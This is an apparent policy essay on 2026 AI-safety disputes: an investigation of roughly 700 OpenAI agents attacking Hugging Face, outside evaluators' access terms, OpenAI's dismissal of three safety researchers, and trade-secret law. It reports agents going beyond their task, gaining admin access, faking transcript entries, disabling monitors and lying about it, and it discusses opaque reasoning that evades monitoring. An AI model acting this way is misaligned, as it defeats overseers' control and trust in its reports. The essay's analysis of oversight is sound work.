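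A reader of the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted OpenAI to allow the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. The complaint is fair about the terms but less fair about the result, because OpenAI gave the investigators more data when they asked, and nobody could have forced it to let them in at all.

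### What the two reports contained

Both reports came out on 26 August. The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate, which OpenAI had not intended, and about 700 that had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the second figure with the earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. The investigators thought the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test would be scored rather than steal its answers. Some had understood that the attack lay outside their task and joined anyway. Agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently always as small experiments in tampering with the record.

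OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledged that the outside assessment had informed the company's own analysis. Its main omission was the agents' reasoning. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that the report quotes essentially nothing from the models, and nothing from employees explaining their own decisions. The excerpts in METR's report are the best public evidence of why hundreds of agents went along with an attack.

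OpenAI's report covered matters that the outside investigators had no mandate to examine. The most embarrassing was the one in Axios' headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The article also described how agents had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so the public has only the company's account of what its staff noticed and when. The admission is probably true, since a company has little reason to invent warning signs it missed, but there may have been other signs it did not disclose. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) drew attention to what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

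### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, 13 days after the reports. Some of his claims are much better supported than others, so his claims deserve attention apart from the arguments already discussed over his timing, his publicists and his lack of documents.

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. In the thread, which International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes at length, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had not grasped how high the stakes were. He said Anthropic's staff had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He added that people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that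 many executives toned this down for the press.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, responded publicly the same week. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave equal prominence to Hubinger's admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hubinger added that today's models pose no extinction threat and that the company was trying its best.

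Coxon's charge of irresponsibility is weaker. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and that he told Axios he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried about what the company would do as the pressure grew. He left before any of his Anthropic stock vested, which took six months.

Others had made similar arguments before Coxon. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from AI companies' staff, had called for a collective slowdown, while Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. David Robinson also wrote an essay on leaving OpenAI. The letter had many signers, but they did not have to give up their jobs, and a resignation gives reporters a single person to interview. Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views on X, according to Mint, though one person can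 account for several views.

Congress paid attention, if Nate Soares's account is right. On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident and similar risks across the industry. Within a month, Congress had received a forecast from someone who had resigned and findings from people who had read the transcripts. Neither had led to a federal law by early November.

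### The pledges and the terms

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's thread, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed embedded outside evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Both companies also made promises about publication, with Amodei saying evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control" and OpenAI referring to "editorial independence".

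In private, however, both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company staff watch the evaluators, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time.

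Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only its usual right to redact confidential material, not approval over whole reports.

Later in October Anthropic announced its terms with METR, described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models stayed off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. UA.News'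 *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment, and compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The comparison flatters Anthropic, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, did not get these terms. It reviews one chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs approval before it can publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after that review.

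In OpenAI's own earlier experiment, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October that left out redacted material the evaluators could not independently disclose. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

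On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded evaluation. All four study how AI models behave or work internally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements were short, evaluators had no access to the company's internal chat system, and nobody was assigned to check whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments. Transluce could not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's main audience was OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it look more like a contractor than an inspector.

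The table compares five of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | What the company could keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI, July to August | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages | Any non-public information, with important cuts marked |
| METR and Redwood monitoring pilot at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Everything but a broad summary, with redactions that the evaluators could not disclose |
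| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment staff see | Narrow categories, and METR can dispute each cut publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | The whole review, since Anthropic must approve it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |

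Apollo's agreement also sensibly bars it from publishing what an employee says in an interview unless Apollo confirms the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

### How much the critics changed

Criticism and concessions were frequent between July and November, but several other things were happening at the same time, so it is difficult to say what caused the concessions.

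Much of the pressure on the companies came from the incidents themselves. Without the attack there would have been no inquiry, and the attack gave every later warning a concrete example, which Coxon himself cited. Mint notes that both companies had disclosed cases in which their models escaped test environments or got into real computer systems, so each would have had reason to reassure staff, customers and officials even if no one had resigned.

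Some of the apparent responses to criticism had also begun earlier. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and in March 2026 it reported on a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The pilot at OpenAI started on the day the company announced the Hugging Face incident, so the parties had presumably arranged it beforehand. Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon's thread. Companies rarely agree that quickly to give outsiders desks and laptops, so I suspect the plan already existed and the resignation affected when he announced it.

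Rivalry best explains Altman's pledge. He made it in response to Anthropic's, on the day Amodei's essay appeared. It was attractive to OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic for researchers and could put off much of the burden. By November OpenAI was describing its agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that it and five other companies signed in late September. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

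The companies also had their own reasons to let evaluators in. The pilot found security holes for OpenAI to fix, at little cost. Both companies may sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and investors will ask about agents that break into other people's systems. NDTV also notes that the companies present outside evaluation as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down. Of the changes the letter-writers and resigners wanted, outside evaluation delayed the companies least.

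The critics still had a fair amount of influence. Most of the inquiry's questions were ones METR had published, and METR's complaints about missing data led to a fourfold increase in transcripts. Criticism had its clearest effects on the terms of an investigation, such as its questions and data, after a company had already decided to admit outside investigators. In September more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's terms with METR, a month later, went a long way towards meeting the first two requests.

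The timing of that change tells us a little about its cause. One person told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. The story reported the change, so its publication cannot have caused it, although a reporter's questions can worry a company before publication. The evaluators' bargaining may have mattered more, since Amodei had promised them, in front of the whole industry, freedom from editorial control and could hardly announce a deal without it.

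A pledge can be useful in this way even when the company falls short of it. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled watching auditors haggle over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly committed to far more. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" and said nobody had a good answer.

Better evidence would separate these explanations:

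- **Dated drafts of Amodei's commitment.** If Anthropic had written down METR's terms before 8 September, Coxon gets little credit for their content.
- **Successive versions of the evaluators' contracts.** OpenAI let METR mark important redactions in the inquiry but not in the pilot, which had started eight days earlier. That may show the effect of publicity. It may equally show that live security holes need more secrecy than a finished attack.
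- **A company with critics but no similar incident.** Google's staff protested publicly that autumn, but over military work and gagging clauses. If Google admits evaluators on Anthropic's terms, rivalry or the White House accord becomes the likelier cause.
- **What happens when the attention passes.** A company that acted mainly to quiet its critics has no reason to renew an evaluator's access next year, and one that found the evaluators useful does.

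### Whether the warnings were alarmist or self-serving

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made clear in his response to Coxon that the White House had little patience with the calls to slow down. Sceptics say that the warnings exaggerate the danger and that they help the companies, and both claims can be partly tested.

Whether Coxon exaggerated depends on the statement. His claim that people building AI privately fear extinction has good support, because a senior colleague confirmed it under his own name, though their fear could be mistaken. Coxon's suggestion to *The Wall Street Journal* that things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027 is specific enough to embarrass him if it turns out to be wrong. Nobody can check the claim about the end of the decade yet.

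He also told CNN that OpenAI's agents had hacked into other companies' systems "entirely of their own accord", which is half right. The agents chose a target outside their task, and METR found that some of them knew this. But OpenAI had set them hacking exercises, some of which were impossible, and had reduced their safeguards. Leaving that out makes the agents sound more spontaneous than they were. Sceptics, however, leave out that the public first thought one or two agents were involved, when there were about 700, so the early accounts understated the attack.

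Coxon was also more careful in interviews than in the thread. He said on CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction and that the worst they could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. Hubinger made the same distinction. An alarmist would be unlikely to have volunteered this, but many of the people who saw "could kill us all" on X will not have seen the interview.

The crudest version of the charge that warnings serve the companies is that saying a product might end the world advertises how powerful it is. Coxon denied that this was a marketing stunt, and he had given up his Anthropic stock, so he had nothing to gain from a rise in its value. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, but telling customers that the company has no plan for its most dangerous future product would be an odd way to advertise.

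A better version of this criticism concerns Amodei. A slowdown that everyone observed would suit a company already near the front, and fear of rivals gives a leader a convenient reason to keep going until everyone agrees to stop. The only commitment he made for Anthropic alone concerned evaluators, while the parts that would actually slow development waited for other companies and governments. A cynical executive would do this, but so would a sincere one who thought that stopping alone would merely hand the lead to somebody careless. We can't tell from the essay which he is. Only an act that hurt the company, such as a pause that lost it customers, could show that. OpenAI gave something up when it halted its biggest training run for weeks over the summer, just after it had a serious accident.

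Even if the companies do benefit, the warnings could still be true, but the benefit would be a good reason to have someone else check them. The administration seems to accept part of this, because Trump signed the September accord alongside the executives and independent evaluation was one of its four measures. But the accord does not say how evaluators should work or who picks them, and Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it.

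### Invited investigators and public critics

The summer gave a fairly direct comparison between investigators whom a company invites and critics who speak without permission.

The investigators had a clear advantage in access. Coxon had worked inside both companies but produced no records, and his confidentiality duties may well have barred him from doing so. In six days, with OpenAI's cooperation, the three investigators produced a count of the attackers, a sequence of events and excerpts of the agents' reasoning. No outside critic could have found this information, and an insider who leaked it would have risked a lawsuit.

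They do worse on independence, despite METR's precautions. METR takes no fees from the companies it assesses, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it can afford to refuse a bad contract. But it cannot do its work without access, which the companies grant. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's footnote is a rare case of an evaluator confirming this about itself. Coxon did not face that pressure because he had already left.

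Companies have reasons for their caution. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. But some of the remedies would also do harm. If companies barred whole organisations, not just individual staff, from working with two developers at once, METR could not assess both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would lose one of the few bodies able to compare them.

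Public critics' clearest advantage is their freedom to publish. Coxon could say what he liked about the companies' judgement, and nobody edited his tone. METR could not publish non-public information that OpenAI wanted removed, and was not allowed to ask about training, remedies or the company's own conduct. The two kinds of criticism are more useful together, since it takes someone with no access to lose to point out that an evaluator's terms are poor. Outsiders such as Mowshowitz did so within days of OpenAI's November announcement.

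Around the same time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and OpenAI will be able to answer them. But a court can order the company to hand over documents about what its staff knew before July, a subject METR could not examine.

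## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

Within weeks of the reports on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, one of three outsiders it had allowed to study the attack. On 1 October 2026, the company dismissed three of its own safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information, but they say that they leaked nothing and that the company's reasons were a pretext.

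The case is a good test of the objection that critics give away trade secrets. The secret was the design of a model, and the researchers believed that a model's design could determine whether people can follow its reasoning.

### From the Astra report to the dismissals

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Wang was a co-author. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times, staff at some AI companies spent the summer of 2026 discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less of it down.

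Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

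On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about an industry-wide race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks an official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

Security officers called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the officers named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Signal can delete messages automatically, and some of the three had turned this feature on. A week later the company called them to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates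 the dismissals to 1 October.

*The Wall Street Journal* broke the story that day. Common Dreams noted that OpenAI at first would not identify the researchers, the outside organisation or the information involved. The three posted a letter to OpenAI's leadership on 8 October, and the company answered on X the next morning, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In the letter, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models, and let its researchers talk openly with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed.

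Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, had written to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and requested answers by 13 November. Democrats did not control the House at the time and could not compel a reply. They will control it from January 2027 and will then be able to issue subpoenas through its committees.

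### What each side says

The three researchers describe different reasons for their dismissals, and OpenAI has answered some of their points.

| Researcher | What they say OpenAI told them | Their answer | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He breached trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" | It had not approved Signal, but that was not the only reason for the dismissals |
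| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, and he had permission to talk to Greenblatt | The mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once | It had no problem with the access itself |

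In its fullest public statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It added that it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company alleging a "pattern of misconduct". The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

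Several important points remain unproven:

- **Who spoke to The Information.** Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential information, and the three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with any outsider. OpenAI's public charge of mishandling information is lesser than a charge of leaking it to a reporter.
- **What the three shared.** OpenAI has named no document, message or fact.
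- **Whether their criticism counted against them.** Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have treated a less outspoken employee in the same way.

OpenAI had tolerated much open dissent. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written, as an OpenAI employee, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. By Wang's count, 1,386 people had signed the July letter on slowing AI development, and there is no sign that OpenAI dismissed any of its staff for signing. The company therefore probably did not fire the three simply for their opinions. They could still have lost its trust by working closely with outsiders on a subject where it had a valuable secret.

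A company may reasonably object when staff use disappearing messages with an outside investigator, because it can't check what they told him. But for the same reason, OpenAI can't use those messages to prove a leak. OpenAI's response to Wang is the most puzzling. If it had no problem with her access to the inbox, it must have objected to something she did with it or to something else, and it has not said which.

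### Why companies hide a model's design

A model's architecture is the plan of its computations, including how many layers it has, how information passes between them and what it can store while working on an answer. An experienced engineer can explain a good architectural idea in a few minutes, whereas taking a large model's weights means copying an enormous file.

Finding the idea is the expensive part. A company may train many test models before one design works at full scale, and a rival that learns which one worked can skip the failures. Even knowing only that an approach works helps the rival decide where to spend its computing budget.

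There is also a security argument, since foreign governments and criminals who want a powerful model can use the same hints as competitors and may care less about safeguards. The Free Press Journal reports that a few weeks before the dismissals, authorities arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Outside evaluators are targets too, as the theft of METR's access key showed.

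Anthropic gave some support to this argument in October, when it told staff to share information with METR but excluded model architectures because of the high risk of a leak. Anthropic had nothing to gain from helping OpenAI justify the dismissals, so the worry about leaks is probably genuine across the industry.

Disclosure could even hasten what the researchers feared, because competitors who learned that a less readable design had made Astra stronger would each have a reason to try it. This is close to the race Pachocki described.

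### Why the design also matters for safety

Most reasoning models work through a long problem largely by writing text, a small piece at a time, and building on what they have already written. A person or another AI system can read this scratchpad and look for signs of deception. OpenAI's researchers used the scratchpads to work out how hundreds of agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the outside investigators needed them to establish the agents' motives.

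The Hans India calls the feature at issue in Astra "opaque recurrence". A recurrent design generally feeds the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, back through the network so the model can take more steps before writing anything. AI researchers call reasoning in this form neuralese. The extra steps can improve the answers, but a monitor that reads only text will miss what happens in them. Pachocki disputed The Information's report, so it is uncertain how well this describes Astra. OpenAI has separately disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, and in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about having done so.

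The same sentence about a model could therefore both give competitors a hint and warn the public. OpenAI can give the public part of that warning without helping competitors. It has published tests of how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning, and poor results on such tests would show that a model had become harder to monitor, but not why.

Greenblatt and Balesni wanted an agreement in which companies would promise to avoid a whole type of design. Test results would not be enough to check compliance. Outsiders would have to know which type of design was banned, and someone would have to look inside each company's models to see whether it had kept the promise. An embedded evaluator bound by confidentiality could do that, but Anthropic's terms with METR exclude the information such an evaluator would need.

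### What trade-secret law protects

OpenAI did not sue the researchers. If it had, it would have relied on the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 or a similar state law, and the case would have gone through these steps:

1. **Identify the secret.** Besides showing that the information is valuable because it is secret, the company must show that it took reasonable measures to protect it and that others can't easily work it out. An unreleased architecture would almost certainly qualify. The opinion that companies should avoid opaque designs would not.
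2. **Show that the employee misused it.** It is enough that she disclosed the secret without consent when she knew, or should have known, that she had a duty to keep it. The company doesn't have to show that she sold it or wished to do harm.
3. **Ask for a remedy.** A court can order her to stop and make her pay for the company's losses or her own gains, with up to twice as much again if she acted wilfully and maliciously. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges too, but they have to prove that she intended an economic benefit to someone other than the owner.

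Public benefit is not a general defence. The main exception, section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, gives a person immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a court filing that is sealed from the public. If she sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case under similar precautions. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality contracts, or they can't recover the extra damages or their legal fees from the employee.

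An engineer at an AI company might believe that a new design has made a model impossible to monitor. If she suspects that this breaks the law, she can safely describe the design to a lawyer or, in confidence, to the California attorney general's staff. SB 53 may help her if the company's published safety framework promises monitoring, but it doesn't forbid companies from building models whose reasoning nobody can read. If she suspects no legal violation, the immunity doesn't cover her, even if she speaks only to an official.

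Telling METR or Redwood would be riskier for her, because they are private nonprofits and their staff are not government officials. The statute covers disclosures made to officials "indirectly", and a lawyer might argue that this includes telling a nonprofit that agreed to carry her report to an agency. It would be hard to argue the same for a nonprofit that wanted the information for its own research. A newspaper is further outside the exception, because the statute requires the disclosure to be made in confidence and a newspaper's purpose is to publish.

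These limits make sense because an official can act on a secret without publishing it, and lawyers have a professional duty to keep their clients' confidences. But the immunity is most useful when officials understand what they are told, and many of the people best able to judge an unusual architecture work at AI companies or nonprofits such as METR.

Officials may also struggle to get information by other means. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September, two months before suing it over the Hugging Face attack. His complaint says that OpenAI supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. An engineer with evidence of a violation could lawfully give Bonta's staff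 information the company had withheld.

The immunity protects an employee from liability under trade-secret law but does not itself stop a company from dismissing her. Most American employers can fire people for any reason that the law does not forbid, including the use of an unapproved app for company business. OpenAI therefore didn't need to prove that the information was a trade secret, or even that it had left the company. The three might have a claim under the separate laws on retaliation, depending on what they had reported and to whom.

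### xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law

A company that asks a court to protect its secrets has to be more specific, as Elon Musk's xAI discovered in 2026. California's AB 2013, which took effect that January, requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to post a summary of their training data. The summary has to cover matters such as:

- the sources and owners of the datasets
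- their approximate size and when the company collected them
- whether the company bought or licensed them
- whether they contain personal data or copyrighted work.

The law doesn't require companies to publish weights, architecture or the datasets themselves, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains. It has no enforcement provision of its own, so the attorney general has to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

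xAI sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it would destroy trade secrets and so take the company's property without compensation. On 5 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it while the case continued. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but criticized xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". xAI had not shown what was distinctive about its own datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, apparently without difficulty, which made xAI's claim harder to believe.

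The property argument is more serious than this first ruling may suggest. In a 1984 case brought by the chemical company Monsanto, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay. It also held that a company has a much weaker claim if it hands over data knowing that the government may disclose them. AB 2013 applies to some systems that companies released before California passed it, so xAI can argue that it had no warning when it built them.

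In its appeal, xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California replied that the law served an important governmental interest in transparency, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. At the hearing on 18 November, the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, was reporting from Law360). They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

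The case between xAI and California is useful mainly for showing what happens to a claim of secrecy when a judge can ask for details. OpenAI's statements about the three researchers are at least as general as xAI's pleadings, but OpenAI has not yet had to defend them in court. A win for California would not establish that a state can make companies publish their architectures, which are probably worth more to a rival than a summary of datasets.

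### Whether secrecy should give way

Katyal argues that intellectual property law can stop civil rights law from dealing with the harm that software does. People often can't tell that they have been harmed. She cites a complaint that Facebook's tools let employers show advertisements for jobs such as roofing and driving only to men. A woman who never saw the advertisement couldn't know she had missed it. Katyal thinks legislators are too reluctant to act, so she also looks for controls inside companies, including stronger protection for whistleblowers to counter trade secrecy.

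Her argument only partly fits the Astra dispute. Job discrimination is illegal, so an insider who gives evidence of it to an official already has immunity under section 1833(b). The argument would help the researchers only if it extended to lawful secrets that matter enough to the public, and someone would then have to decide which secrets qualify.

Defenders of trade-secret law reply that it can lead companies to share more information, as Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argued in 2008. A company that can sue over a leak has less need to restrict access, so it can tell more people. If the law protected people who leak model architectures, OpenAI might respond by restricting new designs to a handful of engineers. Its safety researchers would then learn about a dangerous design later than they do now, and evaluators might not learn about it at all.

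This is a good reason not to create a general right to publish secrets, but a weaker one for treating a confidential report to a qualified evaluator like a leak to a competitor. Congress could add a short list of approved evaluators to the officials and lawyers in section 1833(b) and require the evaluators to keep the secrets. Companies would still face some risk, since each new recipient is another target for spies, but employees could report a technical concern that involved no crime.

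### Defending a dismissal without revealing personnel matters

OpenAI says that it generally keeps individual employment matters private and that a public back-and-forth would not resolve anything. A company in its position faces real constraints on what it can disclose. If it publicizes an employee's misconduct, she may sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. If it describes the information she mishandled, it may confirm a secret that competitors had only guessed at. Mowshowitz, who mostly sides with the researchers, accepts that legal, ethical and practical reasons might prevent OpenAI from explaining itself even if it acted properly.

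Those reasons don't fully explain the company's silence towards the researchers themselves. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three of them with any specific concerns. A private message would have revealed nothing to the public unless the researchers published it, although OpenAI's lawyers may have worried about how it would look in a later lawsuit. The company also said that there was a worse breach than the letter described, which damaged the researchers' reputations without giving them an accusation they could answer. Wang said that people inside the company were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the researchers.

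OpenAI could ask an independent lawyer to read the investigation file, interview the three researchers and publish only a conclusion. If the evidence is as strong as the company says, this would help the company and reveal little private information about anyone.

Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI followed a similar pattern. In one, in April 2024, the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz relayed the details that June in *OpenAI #8* but stressed that they were Aschenbrenner's version. OpenAI later said his concerns had not led to his departure.

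In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the vice-president in charge of product policy, which covers the safety rules for its products. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow ChatGPT to produce erotic material. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

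In both cases, as in October, an employee had objected to something, OpenAI gave a reason related to conduct, and the employee disputed it. Girish Sastry, a former employee, sees a pattern of "vague explanations" that the company expects people to forget. But newspapers seldom notice when a company fires somebody who never criticized it, so the known cases would include critics even if criticism had nothing to do with the decisions. OpenAI also gave more specific reasons in the earlier cases than in October. It told Aschenbrenner which document it objected to, so he could argue publicly about whether the document was confidential.

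### What colleagues said about speaking up

The researchers wrote in their letter that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Korbak told *The Wall Street Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really going on. Pamela Mishkin, another former employee, said the dismissals would discourage dissent and undermine the companies' promises about embedded evaluators, which depend on researchers trusting both their managers and the evaluators.

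All of these people had left OpenAI, and three of them were in a dispute with it. According to Mowshowitz, nobody still at the company commented. Staff may have kept quiet out of fear, but they may also have known too little, expected a lawsuit or agreed with the decision. By contrast, Joshua Achiam criticized the company's subpoenas under his own name the previous October, while still working there.

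The researchers feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but OpenAI and METR signed an agreement on 16 November. By then METR had hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators had suspected. The agreement may exclude him, but if OpenAI had strong evidence against him, it is surprising that the company signed with his employer six weeks after the dismissals.

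The letter also asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The rules could say which apps are allowed, who approves a conversation, which subjects are off limits and whether staff may delete messages. Publishing them would reveal nothing about any model. It would also protect OpenAI, which could cite the exact rule an employee had broken if it dismissed someone again.

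## Tobacco, blood tests and a car wrongly accused: public criticism in three other industries

OpenAI has not had to prove its charges against the three researchers, so nobody outside the company can say who is right. Courts, inspectors and engineers did eventually check what critics had claimed in three older disputes, over cigarettes, blood tests and a car. The critics were right about cigarettes and blood tests but mostly wrong about the car, whose maker lost more than four-fifths of its American sales.

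### Jeffrey Wigand and Brown & Williamson

Doctors knew that smoking was dangerous long before Jeffrey Wigand criticised his former employer. Studies in the 1950s linked cigarettes to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General agreed in 1964. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 1954 cigarette manufacturers funded public statements stressing uncertainty about the risk while privately paying for research that confirmed it.

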